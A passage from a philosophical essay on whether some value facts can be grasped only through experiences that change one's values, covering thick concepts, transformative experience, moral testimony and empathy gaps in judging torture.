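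The outsider's three failed rules don't prove that cruelty is shapeless, because a better rule may exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that an outsider could notice what the old cases have in common with a new one and infer whether the word applies. McDowell's followers answer that the relevant similarities are themselves evaluative, which Hare denies. A descriptive pattern may also exist even if nobody who uses the word knows it, just as people could recognise water long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O.

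Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. Its supporters mostly argue that it would explain why outsiders fail. But he points out that people have the same trouble with non-evaluative words. It seems impossible to say what a burn, a migraine and a stubbed toe have in common without using "painful" or a synonym, and philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in other terms. So if nobody can define "cruel" without relying on an understanding of cruelty, the reason may have nothing to do with value.

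He adds that some of the apparent disorder comes from changes of context. A learner who hears people call both a redwood and a bumblebee "old" will find no age that fits both, but if the conversation stays on redwoods, a number of years is enough to pick out the old ones. "Selfish" may work similarly. Once a context settles how much more others must stand to gain for putting oneself first to be selfish, anyone can check whether an act passes that threshold. The outsider would still have to learn where his hosts set the threshold, which depends on their moral views, but they could tell him.

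Step (3) is therefore plausible for a human outsider who has only a list of examples. It is much less certain that he could not succeed in principle, however good his list and his powers of analysis.

### Taking the concept apart

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, thinks that people can criticise thick concepts only if they separate description from evaluation. His example is "cute" as a word for adult women. He thinks people who use it are reacting to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration, desire or envy. A critic of this attitude has to be able to distinguish having that appearance from being admirable. Blackburn also notes that "frugal" is usually praise but becomes a complaint when the frugal person is one's host. This suggests that the word has a fairly stable descriptive content, to which speakers add an evaluation that depends on the occasion. An outsider could learn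 such a word without understanding anyone's admiration for thrift. But "frugal" is a convenient example, because it is much easier to say what frugal people do than what cruel people do.

Elstein and Hurka also separate the two elements, but they accept that nobody can tell which acts are cruel or courageous without making evaluations. They reject step (1). In their view, a thick concept can consist of description and thin evaluation even if the description alone does not determine what the concept covers. Roughly, an act is courageous if it is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of harm, for the sake of something good enough to outweigh it. The Spartans who held the pass at Thermopylae were courageous because saving Greek civilisation was worth their deaths. A man who lets a robber kill him over a nickel is foolhardy. To tell these cases apart, we have to know how much the nickel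 and Greek civilisation are worth, but we don't already have to understand courage.

Elstein and Hurka treat cruelty in the same way, saying that it involves causing something evil out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. If wasting a great talent is an evil, this analysis covers the gifted youth, whom the outsider's second rule missed. The analysis also seems to cover the pianist, so it needs more work, though they offer their analyses only as sketches.

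If something like this is correct, an outsider who has never had the concept of cruelty is in a better position than he seemed. He is an evaluator, so he presumably thinks that some things are good and others bad. He can ask his hosts which things they consider evil and work out from their answers what they will call cruel. A follower of McDowell might object that what counts as good for the purposes of courage depends on prior judgements about courage, so the outsider cannot start from "good". Elstein and Hurka reply that "good" would then mean something different for each virtue. Someone could know that a goal was worth dying for and have no idea whether it was worth pursuing despite distractions, which is hard to believe.

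But what his hosts consider evil may follow no rule either. Elstein and Hurka acknowledge that if judgements about good and evil don't follow rules, judgements about cruelty won't either. The outsider would then need a feel for what his hosts find evil, and their answers to his questions might not give him one.

Väyrynen separates evaluation from thick words more completely, since he thinks it is not part of their meaning. On his view, calling an act lewd normally conveys that it is bad because everyone knows that people who use the word tend to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes some of the evidence. People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, but equally reluctant to say that she isn't or to ask whether she is. If the word simply meant "sexually restrained and good for being so", denying that it applied to her should not commit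 anyone to praising restraint. Someone can also complain without contradiction that this year's carnival was not lewd enough.

Some evidence suggests that evaluation is part of what words like "cruel" mean. It sounds contradictory to say that an act was cruel but not bad in any way, and the philosophers Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter have found that ordinary speakers also dislike such sentences. Väyrynen can answer that denying an evaluation listeners take for granted sounds odd even when the evaluation isn't part of the word's meaning. The linguistic evidence does not clearly settle the matter.

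On his view, an outsider who learned "cruel" would learn to recognise a kind of act, and whether acts of that kind are bad would be a separate question. The word would be no easier to learn, because a word can be hard to define without being evaluative, but this difficulty would not show that any value fact was hidden from the outsider.

### How far in the outsider has to go

If McDowell is right that no description will teach the outsider to use "cruel", it still matters what would. He might have to adopt his hosts' outlook and start to care about cruelty as they do, or he might only have to imagine caring about it. He might instead defer to them and ask about each new act, but then he could not apply the word when they were not around.

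In a passage that Elstein and Hurka quote, McDowell allows that an outsider could predict how a community uses a word without sharing its admiration for the acts in question. He denies only that the outsider could do this "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Williams, who endorsed the argument, wrote that an observer such as an anthropologist must "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a word like "chaste". She has to see what would matter to her if she held the local sexual morality, and she can then tell which new acts the locals would call chaste. She doesn't have to adopt that morality, and she can live as she did before when she goes home.

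A lapsed Catholic, for example, can usually tell which jokes her grandmother would find blasphemous. She may be better at it than many believers, though she no longer thinks blasphemy is wrong.

Williams also made a claim that seems to count against such examples. He imagined a *hypertraditional society*, whose members reflect very little and use only thick concepts. Allan Gibbard made up a word for one of these concepts, "gopa", which expresses approval. A member of this society may know that a certain act is gopa. Williams thought that if she then began to ask whether her people's way of judging acts is a good one, she might lose the concept, and her knowledge with it. A reflective evaluator might then be unable to hold on to an outlook she had examined and rejected. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, she might instead keep the concept and stop using it to guide her life, roughly as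 the lapsed Catholic has done.

Williams thought that an outsider could understand an outlook she rejected. He accepted that a sympathetic outsider could learn to speak the hypertraditional society's language, but he doubted that she could translate "gopa" into her own. Her readers at home might have to learn the word as she did. The concept would then be hard to convey, and a short summary of what the locals value might well fail to convey it.

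That would not mean she could convey it only by changing her readers' values. If people can master an outlook's concepts just by imagining the outlook, premise (2) is false of those concepts, because people can learn them without changing their terminal values. The anthropologist can then ask whether a world full of acts that are not gopa is bad, and answer by her own standards.

Elstein and Hurka distinguish between what a community counts as courageous, which depends on what its members believe to be good, and what is courageous, which depends on what is good. The anthropologist can learn the first through imagination. Someone could object that she has then learned only how the locals talk, and that perhaps nobody can appreciate how bad blasphemy is without sincerely feeling a believer's horror at it. But converts to a code of honour also come to feel that an insult requires bloodshed,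 and the feeling does not show that it does. Conversion would give the anthropologist the second kind of knowledge only if the outlook happened to be correct. Perhaps only those who share a correct outlook can see that it is correct, but that is a further claim, which shapelessness does not support.

Some outlooks may be so hard to imagine from outside that an observer has to live for years with people who hold them before she can use their concepts, and some observers will be converted along the way. Learning a concept can therefore change a person's values, but if even one observer masters it without being converted, the change isn't necessary for learning it.

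The judge who has never felt pain also needs relevant experience to imagine from. The outsider can try to imagine minding cruelty because he has been in pain and has presumably resented things people did to him. The judge has less to draw on and might picture the victims' outrage quite wrongly. Living among people who hate cruelty would not fix that, because she lacks the feeling of pain, not their outlook.

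## Experiences that change the values of those who have them

The judge could get the feeling she lacks by accepting the doctor's offer of a week of pain. But she would have to decide before she knew how the week would affect her values, and afterwards she might assess her decision by different standards. The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described such decisions in the 1980s.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* compares decision theory with Newton's physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) illustrates her three sizes of decision with a trip to the supermarket. Planning the week's groceries is a medium decision, because the shopper has fairly stable preferences and can weigh them against prices. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision,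 because she has no reason to prefer any of them and just picks one. A big decision would change the preferences she plans with.

Ullmann-Margalit calls making a big decision *opting*, and gives it four features:

- It is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires.
- She cannot reverse it, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows that she has a real choice and that it is this momentous.
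- The life she rejected stays in her mind, and she may measure the life she chose against it.

Her examples include Edward VIII's abdication and defections from the Eastern bloc. People who know their lives are about to change but feel they have no choice are *converting*, as the Apostles probably were when they left their families to follow Jesus. People who, like many drug addicts, take a series of small steps without noticing where they lead are *drifting*. The judge would be opting, but the argument about hidden value facts does not depend on her having a choice. A conscript may also come home from the front with different values, and we can ask what he learned there.

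Ullmann-Margalit compares the change that follows opting to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces. So many of the person's beliefs and desires shift at once that she cannot work out the result beforehand, whereas in ordinary learning she can work out what to believe from her old beliefs and the new evidence. Her beliefs and desires form what Ullmann-Margalit calls her *rationality base*, the basis for assessing whether her actions are rational. She can use only her present base to choose between options that would each give her a new and unknown one.

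Ullmann-Margalit doubts that anyone can make the best possible choice in this position, but she suggests that breaking the big decision into small, reversible steps is a reasonable strategy. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man could live with him first. The judge could ask for ten minutes of pain and then decide about the rest of the week. The risk is that someone who does this starts to drift, since addicts also take small steps, many of which seem reversible at the time.

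### Vampires and parents

L. A. Paul made the problem famous with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire, with no way to change back. A friend who has already accepted tells her that he hesitated because drinking blood seemed disgusting, but that he is now very happy and that only vampires can understand the value of being one. He may have discovered something wonderful, or, as Paul points out, Dracula's kiss may twist people's desires, in which case his enthusiasm is just one of its effects.

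Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Many people decide whether to have one by imagining life as a parent and comparing it with the life they have now. She argues that they cannot make this comparison, because people don't know what it is like to be attached to their own child until they have one. The attachment also changes what parents care about, so people deciding whether to have a child cannot assume they will still want what they want now.

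Paul distinguishes two ways in which an experience can change someone. An *epistemically transformative experience* teaches her something she could not have learned without it. A *personally transformative experience* changes her core preferences or values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a first taste of Vegemite is probably only epistemically transformative. Events can also change people's values without teaching them anything. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, mentions a pill that scrambles a person's brain and so changes who she is. Strictly speaking, Paul counts an experience as transformative only if it does both.

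The argument about hidden value facts also requires an experience that both changes the judge's values and teaches her something. Premise (2) already requires the week of pain to change her values. But if it changed them without teaching her anything, it would be like Chang's pill, and nobody would think she had been missing a fact.

The argument also requires that the judge cannot learn what the pain is like without her values changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a change in values may result from what a person learns or may just happen alongside it. If it just happens alongside, a doctor might be able to give the judge the pain and protect her values, much as an anaesthetist can often prevent nausea after an operation. Paul thinks that people's values change because of what they discover. That would make the two changes harder to separate, though doctors can sometimes block an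 effect without removing its cause.

Elizabeth Harman doubts that parenthood fits Paul's definition. People who have looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, have some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that someone with enough such experience may already have been transformed, so becoming a parent would not be transformative for her. This makes Paul's claim about parenthood hard to refute, because she can say that anyone who knew what to expect had already been transformed.

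Parenthood also differs from the judge's case. A new mother comes to care more about her child than about any other because she has formed an attachment, not because she has discovered that her child matters more or because something has corrupted her. If she had adopted a different baby, she would have come to love that one. She may well have learned how good it is to love a child, but her new priorities do not show that childless people are wrong about which children matter. So parenthood can be transformative in both of Paul's senses without revealing a fact about value that would justify the new values.

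### An unknown value and a changing scale

According to the standard theory of rational choice, a person should choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is calculated by multiplying the value, or *utility*, of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100. Its expected value is 0.5 × $105 − 0.5 × $100 = $2.50, so someone who wants to maximise her expected winnings should take it. A more cautious person might compare only the worst outcomes and decline. Both methods require her to know what the outcomes are worth to her.

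Transformative experiences cause two problems here. First, the person does not know what number to assign to the new life because she does not know what living it would be like. Second, the experience would change her utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, from *u*₁ to *u*₂, and the standard theory has no rule for which one she should use.

The first problem looks like ordinary uncertainty. Someone who does not know how much he would value being a father can average over the possibilities. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that he would rate fatherhood at 9 and a 30% chance that he would rate it at 2, its expected value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

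Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, criticise Paul's claim that transformative choices cannot be rational if one accepts the usual picture of rational decision-making. They object that this picture requires only reasonable beliefs about how good an experience would be, which a person can have without knowing what it would be like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make a similar point with a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they cannot describe, and this is reason enough to look. Chang adds that people can assign at least a rough value to most new experiences; for example, someone without children knows that having a child is not as bad as being boiled in oil.

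Paul replies that people who rely on such evidence are not choosing on the basis of what their lives would be like, although that is often what they care about most. She also replies that to choose *authentically*, a person has to assign the values herself and not take them from other people. These replies may matter to someone deciding whether to have a child, but they matter much less to the judge, who wants her verdict on the world to be correct and has no special reason to want it to be authentic.

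She would have difficulty finding the right probabilities. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance is a half. The judge is in a similar position because most people first feel pain in infancy, and their reports may be a poor guide to how pain would affect an adult who had never felt any.

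### Giving each self a say

Averaging over possible ratings does not solve the second problem. Even if the prospective father were certain he would rate fatherhood at 9 after having a child, he might rate it at 2 now, and he would still have to decide which rating to act on.

Richard Pettigrew worked on this problem after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for changing selves*, a blog post about his book of the same name, he explains that he treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. In the book, he proposes that a person should make decisions using her current probabilities and a weighted average of her selves' utilities.

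Suppose that a woman is deciding whether to emigrate. To keep the sum simple, leave out her past selves and assume that she knows how her values would change:

| | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 5 | 2 |
| Her later values | 1 | 9 |

Let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her later self. Then:

- Staying scores 5*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 4*w*.
- Going scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*.

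Staying wins only if 1 + 4*w* is greater than 9 − 7*w*, so *w* must exceed 8/11, or about 0.73. With equal weights, going wins by 5.5 to 3. The threshold is high because her present self prefers staying by only 3 points, while her later self prefers going by 8.

The sum assumes that a point means the same on both scales. This is a large assumption, because many different sets of numbers fit the same choices. If we halve the later self's scores to 0.5 and 4.5, she would still make all the same choices, but staying would have the higher total whenever *w* exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. If we multiply her original scores by ten, *w* has to exceed 80/83, or about 0.96. So the result depends on how strongly each self cares compared with the other, which we cannot learn from their choices alone.

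The sum also counts the scores of a later self who may never exist. If the woman stays, she will presumably keep her present values, and both her selves will give staying a 5. Going still scores 9 − 7*w*, so staying scores higher if *w* exceeds 4/7. With this way of counting, the result also depends on where each scale has its zero. If we subtract 4 from both of the emigrant's scores, her preferences stay the same, but the score for going becomes 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 3*w*. Staying then scores higher if her present self has any weight at all. A real emigrant might give everything higher or lower scores just because her standards had changed, an effect psychologists call *response shift*.

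Pettigrew tries to put the scales into common units by matching intervals. Roughly, he finds a difference that both selves care about equally, such as the difference between a night with toothache and a night without, and adjusts the scores until that difference is the same size on both scales. This may work for the emigrant, but it would not work for the judge if the week of pain changed how much she minded toothache, as it very likely would.

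According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul (2022) also doubts that such comparisons are meaningful. She further objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people. The woman is deciding whether to become the emigrant, so the emigrant is not a stranger whose wishes she has to balance against her own.

Paul's own solution avoids these comparisons by letting a person ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, rather than how good it would be. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds some truth in this for a narrow range of cases, such as safely trying a new taste when nothing important is at stake. *Choosing to be changed* objects that a person's sense of who she is and her moral reasons matter too. A man who became a father mainly to find out what it was like would be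 using his child to satisfy his curiosity. The value of discovery is also limited, since hardly anyone would agree to be boiled in oil to find out what it is like.

Discovery would be an excellent reason for the judge to accept the doctor's offer, but neither it nor a weighted average would help her decide whether to trust her verdict afterwards. The woman who may emigrate wants to be fair to her different selves, whereas the judge wants to know whether a world is acceptable. Suppose the judge calls the world acceptable before the week and unacceptable afterwards. If the question has a correct answer, one verdict is wrong, and she gains nothing by averaging it with the right one. She has to find out whether the pain taught her something or only changed her mind.

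### Has she learned something or been corrupted?

1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) observes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. Two such veterans from the same unit might each say that the war taught him what really matters, but disagree about what that is. Most of us would say that the kind one learned something and that the war corrupted the callous one, but we say so because we already think kindness is better. Anyone judging between them would have her own values in question too, so she would need a test that doesn't assume the answer.

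Someone whose values have changed might ask whether she would have approved of the change beforehand, but the answer does not settle whether she has learned something. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, makes the test attractive. The Russian is a socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and he fears that wealth will destroy his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Many readers will side with the young man against the rich man he may become. But suppose he has a cousin who despises the peasants and fears that running an estate and meeting them every day will make him care about them. The cousin tells his wife the same thing. If he does come to care, he has plausibly learned something, although the prospect would have appalled him. Approval beforehand does not guarantee learning either,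 since a recruit might join a death squad to rid himself of pity and succeed in doing so.

Approval afterwards may seem a better test, because by then the person knows what the experience was like. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring like his friends. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy about it. The change was bad by the values he held before it but good by those he held afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether he made the right decision and asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

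Approval afterwards is a problematic test because the experience may have produced the approval. Pettigrew discusses a version of this problem for *nudges*, which are ways of presenting options that steer people towards one of them. Some people think that a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it by her own standards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that a nudge towards a transformative experience can pass this test just because the experience changes the person's values. The callous veteran is a similar counterexample, since he may be glad that he is no longer soft. Requiring approval both before and after does not solve the problem, because the death squad recruit approves at both times.

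People can also regret learning something. Chang opens her paper with a joke about an angel who offers the head of a philosophy department a choice of wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. The head chooses wisdom, then says that she should have taken the money. Her regret is a poor reason to think that she did not become wise.

A more objective test would vary the order of the experiences. Suppose the doctor gives a large group of similar judges a week of severe pain and a week of intense bliss, and half of them have the pain first. If the judges who had pain last all say that nothing could make up for torture, and those who had bliss last all say that enough bliss could, the most recent experience probably determines their verdicts. If there is one correct answer, half of the judges are wrong. If all the judges give the same verdict, the order doesn't explain it, and the case that they learned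 something from the experiences is stronger.

But the judges cannot use the test alone to tell learning from corruption, though it can make them suspicious of their verdicts. Some corrupting influences work in any order. A sufficiently addictive drug would leave people craving it whether they took it before or after everything else, and their agreement would not show that it was worth craving. Learning can also depend on order. A student who starts with an easy textbook may come to love mathematics, while an equally able one who starts with a very hard book gives up and decides that the subject is pointless. The first student has learned something about the value of mathematics, even though she would not have learned it if she had started with the hard book.

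The American philosopher Agnes Callard describes *aspiration* as the process of working towards new values that one only partly grasps. For example, a student takes a class in classical music because she senses something in it worth loving, although the music mostly bores her and she cannot yet say what is good about it. She knows that her present reasons for listening are inadequate, and she hopes to have better ones later. If the class goes well, she comes to hear what she had been missing.

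The student's partial grasp of the new value guides her throughout, so she is not choosing blindly between two complete sets of values. This makes aspiration a better model for the judge than the vampire case, because the judge already believes that torture is bad and knows that she doesn't fully understand how bad. If she went through the week to understand this better, and not just to see what would happen to her, she would have some standard for recognising success.

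But people can aspire to bad values too. A boy who grows up around gangsters may sense something admirable in their fearlessness and loyalty. He imitates them, lets them correct him, and gradually comes to feel the hatred of informers that he at first only pretended to feel. He has done everything that the music student did. A defender of Callard could say that this isn't aspiration because the gangsters' values aren't worth having. But then the judge would have to know which values are worth having before she could use the test.

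People also learn about value without aspiring to anything. *Wisdom and Perspective* (Tiberius 2005) discusses Ruben Iglesias, a vice president in Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*, whose captors hold him hostage in his own house for months. When they let him into the garden, its beauty astonishes him, and he realises he had never paid attention to it. He had been devoted to his career and had not been trying to appreciate plants. Tiberius thinks people can learn some things about value only by becoming absorbed in an activity or a relationship and temporarily not questioning its worth. For example, a climber who keeps asking herself what climbing is for will not find out what is good about it.

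This supports the claim that some learning about value requires experience, but counts against the claim that the learner must end up with different values. Tiberius expects people to move in and out of these absorbing perspectives. After a time in the garden, Ruben can step back and consider how much attention plants deserve compared with his family and his job. She also says she is not claiming that some truths about value are entirely beyond the reach of reflection. The judge might similarly care only about relief during her week, find afterwards that she values liberty and knowledge as much as before, and reconsider the world with a better idea of what its victims go through. This requires her to retain what she learned after the pain ends.

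Calm reflection is not a neutral test either, because the callous veteran may reflect on his contempt for weakness and find that it fits perfectly with everything else he values.

A more promising approach is to ask whether the judge's old values and what she learned together explain her new verdict. They do if the pain only showed her how much torture victims suffer, because she already cared about their suffering. But if she now also thinks that honesty hardly matters, even when nobody is in pain, nothing she learned explains that change. Some philosophers would leave this question to an *ideal adviser*, a fully informed version of the judge.

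But if the judge's old concern fully explains her new verdict, the week has not changed her terminal values in any way that affects that verdict, and premise (2) is false in her case. If a new terminal value explains it, this approach cannot show that she learned that value, just as it could not show that the cousin was right to start caring about the peasants. Or she may now reject the world partly because she knows more about torture and partly because she cares less about the good lives in it, and she may be unable to tell how much each contributes.

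## How well reports can stand in for the experience

The judge may not need the week of pain. Torture victims have already had the experience she lacks. If they can tell her enough for her to reach a good verdict, she can keep her terminal values as they are, and premise (3) is false.

If she took their word for how bad torture is, she would be relying on *moral testimony*, which means learning a moral or evaluative truth because someone says so. Many philosophers find this suspect. Nobody thinks less of a man for taking a marine biologist's word that octopus is safe to eat. But if he gives up octopus only because the biologist says eating it is wrong, many people feel that he has left out a step, even if the biologist is right.

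The philosopher Alison Hills (2013) discusses several explanations for this in *Moral Testimony*. There may be no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Or the man may have reason not to trust her word, because he should try to reach his own moral understanding or because deferring to others is bad for his character. *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* lists Hills among the "pessimists" about moral testimony, along with Sarah McGrath. McGrath has argued that our qualms about deferring show that we do not think there are moral facts. If we thought there were, we would presumably be as willing to consult an expert on the ethics of eating octopus as an expert on octopus toxins.

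Only the first two explanations would prevent the judge from learning anything. The others concern how she should form her opinions, and they seem less important when other people's lives depend on the result. If she approved a world full of torture because she wanted to work out the answer for herself, the people tortured could reasonably complain.

Pessimists also say that testimony provides at most knowledge, not understanding. The man may know that eating octopus is wrong, but if he has no idea why, he won't know whether eating squid is wrong too. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts this point but denies that it is a reason to disregard reliable testimony. The man can take his friend's word now and read about the octopus's nervous system later. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues, against Hills, that a cooperative speaker can also convey understanding.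 The friend could keep answering the man's questions until he could judge the squid case without her. The victims could help the judge understand in the same way, but if she asked why the pain itself was bad, they could only say that it hurt.

### What she has to know to say no

If a reliable witness tells the judge that a world is unacceptable, she can reject it without knowing why it is.

If she prefers to weigh the good lives against the torture herself, she needs some idea of how bad the torture is, but a rough idea may be enough. Suppose she decides that the good lives could make up for the torture only if a month of it were no worse than losing five years of life. She asks the victims how many years they would give up to avoid another month, and their answers range from ten to forty. She should reject the world whichever answer is most accurate. If the answers had ranged from two to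 ten, she would have needed a better estimate.

Elizabeth Harman doubts that parenthood is transformative in Paul's sense. But she argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) that even if it is, a woman can make a rational decision about it by relying on what other people say about the value of the experience. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses. They are glad that their children exist and may infer that having them made their own lives better, but a parent can reasonably be glad that a child exists even if the parent's own life is worse as a result. Harman thinks that people can generally rely on others' testimony about their lives despite this risk.

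The same confusion could affect testimony about terrible experiences. A soldier who lost a leg might meet his wife in the military hospital and say that he wouldn't change a thing. It would be a mistake to infer from this that losing a leg is not so bad. This kind of error makes bad experiences look better than they were, so it cannot explain why torture victims say that torture is terrible. If anything, it suggests that the judge should be wary when survivors say they are glad it happened.

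In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019), Harman again says that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but she also argues that a false moral belief does not make someone blameless for acting on it. If the judge approves a terrible world because a witness persuaded her to, she cannot excuse herself by saying she thought it was acceptable. She therefore has good reason to consult more than one witness.

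Witnesses may also have more authority on some questions than on others. *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain 2024) discusses David Borman's argument that each of us is best placed to understand our own experiences and interests. Borman concludes that we should accept "first-personal" moral testimony, such as "that's demeaning to me", from people whose experiences differ from ours. On this view, the judge should believe a victim who says his torture was unbearable. But "this world is unacceptable" is not a first-personal claim, because it also concerns the people with good lives, who can give first-personal testimony of their own. After the victims tell her how bad the torture was for them, the judge still has to weigh that against the good lives.

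### Judging torture while in pain

Even an honest and accurate report is of limited use if the listener cannot take it in. People tend to misjudge the force of a state they are not in, which psychologists call an *empathy gap*. A person who has just eaten may underestimate how much she will want lunch tomorrow.

In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein looked for an empathy gap in judgements about interrogation. In four experiments, people judged whether specific tactics were torture or were unethical, some of them while feeling a mild version of the pain that the tactic causes. The comparison is like asking two people, one of them shivering, whether it is torture to lock a prisoner in a freezing cell. The participants in pain were more likely to condemn the tactic.

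This result alone does not show which group judged better. The people in pain might have overestimated the pain of torture, the others might have underestimated it, or both. The researchers addressed this in the fourth experiment, and Loewenstein concludes that we are "biased toward not counting torture as torture". Researchers can check people's estimates of mild pain by letting them feel it. They cannot do this with torture, so any conclusion about how far people underestimate it involves some extrapolation.

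The experiments give premise (1) some support, since the people who were not in pain apparently failed to grasp something about the tactics from a description. They do not support premise (2). A participant who calls the freezing cell torture while she is shivering may have the same values she had an hour earlier and just find the cell easier to imagine. Discomfort may also make her care more about pain for the moment, but a temporary change is not a new terminal value.

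If the effect depended on being in pain at the time, the judge might understand torture better during her week and lose most of that understanding once she had recovered. She would then have to choose between giving her verdict in pain, when she is least able to think about anything else, and giving it afterwards, when the empathy gap has returned.

In an Association for Psychological Science press release about the study, Loewenstein suggests a simpler remedy. He recommends that we define torture very inclusively to compensate for the known bias, and that we rely on intellect because our emotions are a poor guide here. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer reads ten miles an hour too low can add ten to the reading without having to feel how fast she is going. If the judge can correct her estimate in this way, she can get much of the benefit of the experience without having it, which counts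 against premise (3). But she has to know how large the correction should be, and comparing people in mild pain with people in no pain may establish only the minimum.

### Asking someone who has been there

The judge could also use the victims' ratings of the pain instead of trying to imagine it. *Do you know what makes you happy?* (Harvard Gazette, 2009) describes an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues that suggests this can work better than people expect.

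In the first part, 33 female undergraduates went on five-minute speed dates with one of eight men. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy her date, using either the man's photograph and personal profile or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. She then saw the other source, so all the women went into their dates knowing the same things. Predictions based on the report were off by about half as much as those based on the photograph and profile. The paper's abstract gives a sample of 25, presumably because eight of the women had the first dates and only supplied the reports.

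Most of the women did not believe the result. Afterwards, 75% thought the profile and photograph would have helped them make a better prediction about the man they had met, and 84% thought the same about a future date.

In the second part, 88 students wrote a story that someone would supposedly use to classify them as one of three personality types. Half of them read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being classified as each one. The others made their predictions knowing only how another student had felt after being classified as the worst type. The researchers then classified everyone as that type, which included people whose partners usually leave them for someone more suitable. Predictions based on the other student's reaction had 63% less error than those based on the descriptions.

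*Extreme updating*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the descriptions, a photograph and a short profile, contained very little information about what five minutes with a man would be like. The experiment may therefore show only that a report is better than a poor description. The writer also suspected that the women had said they preferred the profile before they knew how little it contained, but withdrew this objection after learning that the women had answered after the date.

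A commenter on the post suggests another explanation, that a woman's opinion of a man moves towards what other women say about him. The design doesn't rule this out, because all the women had seen the report before they met the man, so it could have influenced how much they enjoyed the date. But this influence would have made only those who used the report to make their prediction seem more accurate.

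*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) reproduces a passage in which Gilbert and colleagues say that relying on another person's report works better than imagining an experience when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. Suppose a woman would rate her enjoyment of a party 40 out of 100. She imagines it will be 70, and her neighbour, who went last year, rated it 50. The neighbour's report is off by 10 and her imagination by 30. If her neighbour loves parties and rated it 90, the report would be off by 50, and she would do better to trust her imagination.

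They also think that people differ less than is commonly believed, because emotional reactions depend largely on ancient physiological mechanisms. People everywhere prefer warmth to cold and winning to losing. It is even more plausible that people react similarly to severe burns than to speed dates. Besides, the judge wants to know how bad torture is for the victims, not how she would feel under it, so it does not matter to her verdict if they are more sensitive to pain than she is.

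Another commenter on *Extreme updating* observes that words cannot convey a whole experience but can convey whether it was fun. The judge needs something close to this second kind of information. The victims may be unable to tell her what the pain was like but still able to tell her that it was the worst thing that ever happened to them. Premise (3) requires their reports to lack both kinds of information, and the speed-dating experiment gives us some reason to think that reports can convey the second.

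*My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) reports five studies in which people predicted how a health condition would affect their own happiness. Reports from other people improved the predictions, but participants gave them too little weight, especially when they also had a description of the condition. They imagined that their own happiness would differ from other people's, and hearing from more people did not change this. A US National Science Foundation grant report describes a replication in which a Korean sample also underused such reports. It adds that people expect friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', but the two were equally useful. An evaluator who knew this could decide to give reports more weight, much as Loewenstein recommends for torture.

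The report also has to be made during or soon after the experience. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert warns that people remember very poorly how happy they were. If the same is true of misery, the judge should prefer what victims said at the time to what they say ten years later. But people in agony cannot easily compare it with anything else, so she may have to combine early reports of how bad the pain was with later judgements about what it would be worth giving up to avoid it.

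### Patients, former patients and the public

Health researchers have collected many such judgements because health services want to know how much good a treatment does. In one common method, the *time trade-off*, a person says how many years in perfect health would be as good as, say, ten years with a certain condition. If she says eight, the condition has a value of 0.8 for her.

Patients often rate life with their condition more highly than healthy people do. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) explains, using the example of incurable blindness, that people who imagine such a life overlook its context and poorly imagine how it unfolds over time. They might think about the day someone loses her sight and forget that she will later have ordinary days. Some psychologists attribute part of this kind of error to the questions, because people may predict how they will feel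 about an event, while researchers later ask how they feel in general. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that when healthy people say what they would give up to avoid blindness, they are mainly expressing fear.

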